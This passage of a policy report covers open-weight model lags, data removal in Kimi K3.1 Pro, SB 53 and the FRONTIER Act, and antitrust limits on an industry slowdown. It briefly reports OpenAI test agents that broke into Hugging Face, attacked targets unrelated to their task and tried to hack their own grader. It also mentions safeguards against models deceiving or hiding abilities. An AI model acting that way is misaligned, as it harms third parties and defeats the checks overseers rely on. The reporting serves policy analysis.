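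### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models are behind closed ones. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests, and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 was now in the lead with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

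The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Earlier models had similar lags at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. In 2023, open models were much weaker than closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four tests from that period and gave Meta's Llama 2 a score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

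Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. For hacking, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train their models on public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

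| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

Even the longest of these gaps is short enough to limit what a closed developer can charge for last year's abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on another index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla signed the letter, so it is not neutral in the dispute. Someone who needs the best model available still has to buy a closed one, and Raschka notes that developers may have private models better than anything on sale.

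Open models therefore put competitive pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of that pressure comes from China. A rule that stopped American businesses from using Chinese open models would quickly take away their closest substitutes for closed ones, and it would do little for safety because criminals could still download the models abroad. A rule that stopped American developers from publishing weights would also do little for safety for now, since their best open model trails one that anyone can download from a Chinese company. Both rules would be more useful if China adopted similar ones, and Amodei says testing has to be global to work.

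### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can make an open release less dangerous by removing harmful knowledge before they publish the weights. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both from the open version and kept ordinary programming tasks.

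Moonshot then tested how often each version could write a working attack on real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A model that is very good at programming can apparently work out much of what it needs to know about hacking.

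AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the released model still matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in three simulated networks. Export controls had shut down Mythos 5 for part of the summer. Five months after Mythos 5 launched, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. Uren (2026) had argued in June that progress in open models made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models moot. That goes a little too far, because defenders could use those five months. But a government that restricts closed models and ignores open ones will only delay the danger, and will penalise the companies whose customers it can most easily monitor.

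Removing data may work better for biology, which a model can't easily infer from general programming skill. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models lost little of their other ability, and restoring the missing knowledge was much harder than undoing safeguards added after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so the method is most useful against people who don't already know where to find it.

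### Is dispersed AI safer than concentrated AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of licensing, made the best-known recent case for dispersal in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep it under control. They contrast two ways of dealing with its dangers. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI away from most people, for example by restricting open weights. Resilience means making society better at limiting harm and recovering from it, whoever has the technology.

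Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, partly because falling training costs make nonproliferation hard to enforce. They also argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. An email that asks someone to click on a link might be an advertisement or a fraud, depending on who sends it and where the link leads. The best defences are therefore often outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. If everyone instead relies on a few well-guarded models, one failure can harm everyone at once, as Howard had also warned.

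An incident in July 2026 supports this view. OpenAI disclosed that closed models it was running on an internal test of hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems able to stop one such attack could fend off millions. The Next Web reported that Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI called this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

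People who want to restrict the most capable open models reply that one dangerous release may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nearly everyone uses the model for good purposes. If 1,000 groups around the world wanted to start a pandemic, and an open model gave each of them a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. If a closed developer kept 99% of those groups from using the model, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

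The number of developers also matters. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone. If 20 companies had equally dangerous models, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 64%, assuming their mistakes were independent.

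Resilience can change these figures too. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their orders well enough to make a pandemic attack ten times harder, the 9.5% chance would fall to about 1% without any limit on open weights. Whether such defences are possible depends on the danger. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and can then fix it within days. Amodei worries that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, including open releases, could increase the danger if the people who fear superintelligence are right.

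### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make the dispute less abstract in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a critic should measure marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

1. Say who might misuse the model and how.
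2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, had skipped some of these steps. Showing that a model can describe how to grow a virus proves little if a library book describes it equally well. Using the same test, though, they thought that open image generators had made it easier to create fake sexual pictures of real people, and that victims had few good defences.

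The test guards against banning models for what everyone can do already. One objection is that the baseline rises with each release. If a regulator allowed any model that increased the risk by no more than 10%, ten successive releases could multiply the risk by 2.6 without any of them failing the test. To address this, lawmakers could fix the baseline at a particular date or limit the total risk.

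The result of a marginal risk test also depends on what is in the baseline. Moonshot applied a kind of marginal risk test to K3.1 Pro. It said that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI could do in hacking, and that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Compared with those closed models, the release added little. But criminals could not use the closed models freely, because the developers could block requests and ban customers. K3.1 Pro added much more to what a banned customer could already download.

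Finally, the two sides disagree about what to do when evidence is lacking. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added risk before governments restrict a model. Someone who fears an irreversible mistake would put the burden of proof on the developer, since evidence that arrives after release comes too late. Tests before release could partly satisfy both sides, but they can miss abilities that users discover later.

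### Choices between open and closed

Dispersal looks safer where defenders can repair the damage and use the same tools as attackers, as they often can in computer security. But if a single successful attack could kill millions and defences take years, as with the worst biological dangers, the case for restriction looks clearest. This favours limits on particular abilities over limits on open weights in general. A developer could then publish a model that excels at programming, medicine and law, as long as the developer had removed the knowledge that would help someone start a pandemic.

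Such a limit would not address some dangers of concentrated AI, including the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his co-authors fear. They propose sharing the best models among several independent groups, which would disperse power without giving the weights to everyone. Ten secure developers, for example, could check one another and compete for customers. But those customers would still depend on them, and all ten might refuse to help a particular researcher or foreign government.

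Lawmakers could also delay open releases instead of forbidding them, for example by making developers wait until six months after a closed model with the same abilities first went on sale. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after a matching closed model, so Moonshot would have had to hold it back for about four more months. Amazon would have had to hold back Ergo for about a week. Defenders would get a predictable period in which to prepare, but closed developers would go at least six months without an open competitor at each new level of ability.

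## Transparency laws and the charge of opacity

Transparency laws are a good test of premise 4 of the centralisation argument, the charge of opacity, because anyone can read what the laws require companies to publish. The test also requires comparing this with how much the companies disclosed before the laws took effect.

### How much companies disclosed before the laws

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on how open they are about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information a company disclosed about its main model. Of these points, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power;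 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and three others, they gathered public documents instead, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89% of them. They then invited the companies to object or to disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

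The average in 2025 was 41 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The last three columns below show what share of the available points some of the best-known developers earned on particular topics:

| Company | Total score | Change since 2024 | Training computation | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
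| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | 14 | New | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The fall in the average looks worse than it was. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers made many of the others stricter. They also added four companies that averaged about 22 points, and without those four the 2025 average would have been about 49. Even so, seven of the nine companies they scored in both years lost points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, also reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

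Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out. No company adequately revealed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, though IBM put the total cost of its model at only $10 million. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it.

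Companies that published their models' weights were not always open about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published theirs and averaged 30 points on the index. That average somewhat understates how much outsiders can learn about open models, because the index gives only one point for releasing weights, and anyone who has them can run tests that the developer never did.

American safety laws did not cause this secrecy. The researchers scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before California's law took effect in January 2026. Scores also fell while the market was becoming less concentrated, so competition alone did not make companies more open. It may have made them more secretive, since a company with more rivals has more reason to hide its methods. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data.

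### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied in California since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), omits the outside audit requirement and larger fines that earlier drafts included, though some descriptions of the law still mention them.

The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must have used that much computing power itself, or intend to, so the law doesn't cover a start-up that makes small changes to another company's model. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes its affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid this category by moving its AI work into a small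 subsidiary.

| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public |
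| Summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A company has to explain in its framework how it tests for these risks, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model.

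The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, but it does not set how cautious those frameworks must be. A company could lawfully weaken its framework by dropping a promise, as Anthropic did with its voluntary safety policy in February 2026, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. If Amodei were exaggerating the dangers of Anthropic's own models, as LeCun says he is, the law would give California's attorney general a reason to investigate.

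Companies may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Employees are another source of information. If staff at a frontier developer reasonably believe that it is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the law, it may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or punish them for doing so. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, though an older Californian law protects other employees who report violations. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.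 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings. These rules do not create a new right to talk to journalists.

Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A company that cared only about money might accept such a fine to avoid publishing something embarrassing. But a court case would draw attention to what it was hiding, and the damage to its reputation could cost it more than the fine.

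The law also proposes CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people access to the computing power AI research needs. It sets up a group of 14 academics, trade unionists, public-interest advocates and technical experts to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only if the state sets aside money for it, and even then the group would only write a plan. CalCompute is good evidence that legislators wanted to widen access to computing power, but it can't make up for any harm to competition until someone pays for the cluster itself.

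The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, three advocacy groups that do not develop AI. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments brought it close to its final form.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

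Other states have adopted California's approach, with some additions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the law with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

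The European Union's code of practice gives companies that sign it an agreed way of meeting duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes on developers of general-purpose models. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

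The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the same day. If both chambers have not passed it when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

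| Rule | Who owes the main duties | Main duties | Outside checks | Who is exempt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | None required | Smaller frontier developers owe only basic model reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
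| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None required | Companies below the revenue threshold | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Smaller developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which EU law presumes above 10^25 operations | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and model reports; report serious incidents | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developers of less powerful models; small companies may use simpler methods | Voluntary to sign; the underlying law is binding |
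| Congress, FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Similar to California's, plus registration; report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audits; also licensed assessors for the very largest | Smaller frontier developers owe only model reports and incident reports | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed assessor would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Assessors would report at least every six months. A company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework, so the assessment matters more for safety.

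The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a "national, risk-based framework". The bill goes beyond transparency, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override most state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, probably including much of SB 53.

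### What a law designed to create an opaque oligopoly would contain

If the leading AI companies could dictate a law solely to protect themselves from competition and scrutiny, they would want officials to refuse new developers, or at least impose heavy costs on them. They would also want to keep weights private, safety problems secret and employees quiet, and to choose their own inspectors.

| Feature | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
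|---|---|---|
| Officials can refuse new developers | No | No, though large developers must register and officials can suspend a dangerous model |
| Small developers carry the heaviest duties | No, the duties grow with revenue | No, the duties grow with revenue and spending |
| Developers may not publish weights | No, the framework need only cover security for unreleased weights | No, though publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
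| The public can't see safety information | Partly: incidents and internal risks stay confidential | Partly: the same, but developers must publish audits with some parts blacked out |
| Employees can't report dangers | No, the law protects some of them | No, but the bill adds no protection |
| Companies choose their inspectors | The law requires no inspections | Partly: companies choose and pay them, subject to independence rules |

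California's SB 53 is poorly suited to concentrating AI in a few secretive companies. Its main effect is to make the largest companies tell the public more, and it doesn't stop anyone from entering the market or restrict open models. New York's law is similar on most of these points, and Illinois adds an inspection, which a secretive company would want to avoid.

Critics can make a better case that the EU code is secretive, because signatories send their detailed model reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only when these would help people assess or reduce a serious risk. Officials may know a great deal about a model while customers and smaller competitors know very little. Still, the officials would know more than anyone outside the company would without a reporting duty.

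The FRONTIER Act comes closest to matching the list because of its registration rule. A large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it failed to do so. The statement would cover only matters such as the company's address, main owners and contacts. Officials would have no grounds under the text to reject a complete and truthful statement, so the rule is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one.

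The bill's emergency power is more serious. If the danger was urgent enough, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning for up to 45 days. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until a final one replaced it. The secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, though Congress would receive a copy within three days. Final orders would be public, apart from sensitive details.

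This would still be more open than the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Under the bill, the government, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. Officials could still talk to companies informally, and a company might make changes to avoid an order. But the company would know the legal test and could challenge a final order in court.

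### The record since January 2026

There is no official account yet of how SB 53 is working. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each send the legislature and governor an annual summary. Until then, the law does not require anyone to tell the public how many incidents companies have reported or how many employees have raised concerns.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its voluntary policy as a separate document. Keeping the two separate limits what the law can enforce, because a company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy has not necessarily violated the framework required by law.

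In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Fortune reported that OpenAI had classed its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

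The dispute shows how a transparency law can help people with no access to a company. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's framework and its report on the model to make its accusation. Before SB 53, it could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but not of breaking a Californian law that required OpenAI to keep it. The dispute also shows why a company might prefer vague promises. OpenAI wrote the rule itself, and a clearer one would have left it less room to argue about what the rule meant.

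OpenAI also disclosed its models' break-in to Hugging Face's computers in July, but SB 53 probably did not require it to. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model counts only if it materially increases such a risk.

The FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents. It removes the condition about death or injury and counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the report would have been confidential, so Hugging Face's customers would still have depended on one of the two companies to tell them.

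SB 53 also does not address many of the index's largest gaps. It does not require companies to disclose how much computing power they used, what the model cost or how many people use it. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. A company that complied fully with SB 53 would therefore earn only a modest number of points on the index, mostly for disclosing its risks, its safeguards and how it handles problems. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but people who want to understand the whole industry will need other rules.

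### Could companies comply on paper and stay dangerous?

Some critics think that disclosure laws produce reports rather than safety. Burnat and Davidson use an economic model to explain when this would happen. In the model, a company sells an AI system that has a probability θ of causing harm. A level of precaution e lowers the probability to θ − e and costs the company ke²/2, so each extra unit of precaution costs more than the last. If harm occurs and somebody can prove that the company contributed to it, the company pays a penalty F.

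The chance of proof depends on evidence from the company's own documents and its customers' monitoring, p, and on independent audits, Δ. The expected penalty is F(θ − e)(p + Δ). One more unit of precaution therefore saves F(p + Δ) and costs ke, and the company stops when these are equal:

e = F(p + Δ)/k.

The full model adds a small correction, because customers monitor less when they think a system is safer. In the model, a company would write only the documents the law requires, because extra ones cost money and make it easier to prove fault.

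In their numerical example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company takes no precautions:

| Situation | Precautions (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customers find it hard to switch, and there are no audits | 0.23 | 37% |
| Customers can switch more easily, but there are still no audits | 0.33 | 27% |
| Customers can switch more easily, and audits are strong | 0.60 | 0% |

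The numbers are invented, and the harm disappears in the last row because Burnat and Davidson assumed extremely effective audits. The reasoning is more useful than the figures. SB 53 relies heavily on evidence that companies produce about themselves, so adding audits or making incident reports more complete could do more for safety than requiring a longer framework. Easier switching would also help safety, and it would help new companies win customers, so safety and competition need not conflict here.

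### Objections to disclosure rules

Critics such as Sacks expect mild rules to lead to strict ones, and some evidence supports them. The legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Less than a year after SB 53 became law, Amodei, whose company had endorsed it, called for a power to block models. The FRONTIER Act has much the same publication duties as SB 53 and adds registration and emergency suspension.

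This makes the expectation reasonable, but it does not support the claim that disclosure caused the change. Amodei pointed to what a new model could do, and federal officials began delaying models without using a transparency law. Lawmakers can also make it harder to extend a rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own disclosure and audit duties for catastrophic risk on AI developers of any size. A start-up below the thresholds would be better protected from such duties than it is now.

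Another complaint is that these laws turn the leading companies' own practices into legal requirements. SB 53 itself describes published frameworks as something that "major artificial intelligence developers have already voluntarily established". Anthropic already employed people to write such documents, while a competitor that had just passed $500 million in revenue might have to hire them. The framework must also explain how the company uses "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies have the most influence over that consensus.

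But existing practice varies more than this suggests. In the 2025 index, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not get the point for testing risks and publishing the results at release, which is close to what SB 53 now requires. The law therefore required more change from some of the richest companies than from Anthropic. SB 53 also specifies the topics a framework must cover but not the methods a company must use, so a challenger can write a short framework that suits its own models. The FRONTIER Act could be worse in this respect, since officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large companies would have a reason to push for requirements they already met.

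The objection about confidential reports is mostly right. California's annual summary of incidents will combine reports without naming companies, and only five to eight companies are likely to owe the law's fullest duties. If there were four incidents, a customer won't know from the summary whether one company had all of them. The state has good reason to withhold details of a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but less reason once the company has fixed it. Lawmakers could require publication after, say, six months unless officials found it would still be dangerous.

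Confidential reports can still reduce the companies' power, because officials can act on what they learn and pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, though voters have to rely on officials to do this well. The legislature cited public safety as the reason for the secrecy, and SB 53 does not stop a company from publishing an incident report itself.

Audits would make companies more open only if the auditors were independent. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, and would bar the companies from tying payment to the result. Its licensed assessors would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. An assessor could lose its licence if it missed a serious failure in a model. Congress's investigators would report every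 year on whether assessors were independent and whether new ones could enter the market.

These safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's draft bill, under which evaluators could certify themselves. However, each developer would still choose its assessor from the licensed list and pay the assessor's fees. Having the government assign assessors at random would be a simple improvement. The FRONTIER Act would protect assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the job without that protection, but it also gives assessors less reason to be careful.

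Thresholds can also encourage companies to stay just below them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has spent $1 billion would reach the threshold with only $50 million of revenue over three years, so it would be hard to stay below it while selling much at all. SB 53 would exempt the same company from its main duties until its revenue exceeded $500 million in a single year. However, neither text would require a safety framework from a company that had raised $10 billion but sold nothing, even if it had built the most capable model in the world. The company would only have to report critical incidents and, if it released the model, publish some facts about it.

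Finally, disclosure can help a few large sellers coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997) that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, probably because each company could now see whether the others were undercutting it. Safety reports contain no prices, so they are much less useful for keeping prices high. But they could help each developer see whether its competitors were keeping to their safety limits, which companies would need to know if they wanted to slow down together.

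## Agreements among leading companies to slow down

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking competition law, because competitors are not supposed to decide together how hard to compete. They don't run this risk when a law requires them to slow down. A voluntary agreement is therefore closer than any safety rule to what critics mean by a cartel. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of such an agreement.

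### Why competition law is suspicious

Customers can leave a company that stops improving its product, but they have nowhere else to go if all the leading companies stop together. In the entry model, five competitors that began to act as one would triple the margin between their price and the cost of supplying each unit. An agreement to improve more slowly hurts customers in a similar way, because they pay the same price for a worse product while the companies save money on research.

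An agreement about the pace of innovation can lead to a lawsuit even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices that reduced pollution from cars. The companies settled. Their slowdown made the product more harmful, whereas AI companies say that slowing down would make theirs safer.

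Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Someone who sues under it has to show three things:

1. Two or more independent companies made an agreement.
2. The agreement restrained competition unreasonably.
3. It affected trade between states or with other countries.

The third point is easy to show because AI companies sell all over the world. The first is harder because companies may lawfully watch one another and make the same choice. Courts therefore look for signs of a bargain, such as a company doing something that would hurt it unless its competitors did the same. A company's promise to slow down if the others do is more useful than a vague hope that everyone will, but courts are also more likely to see it as a bargain.

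Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking what effect they had. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can reply that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they are right, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

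Safety is hard to use as a defence under this test. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court could not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would face less legal risk if they only shared test methods or warned one another about attacks, since neither stops them from competing.

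### Why safety advocates want coordination

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor and make nobody safer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors called this a "collective action problem", in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each believes it gains by refusing. *Racing to the Precipice* modelled the same problem mathematically. The national security site Lawfare, which quotes Askell's paper, also quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

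Competition law can discourage even harmless cooperation, because a cautious company's lawyers may advise it not to meet with competitors. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

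Support for a coordinated slowdown had been growing inside the companies. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsing the letter, and Amodei went further on 12 September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been getting better at building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

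He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, are worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
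2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). To carry out the second step by private agreement, the companies would need permission to limit progress, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

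The other companies answered quickly:

| Who | Response |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed in public the same day |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wanted no part in a cartel |
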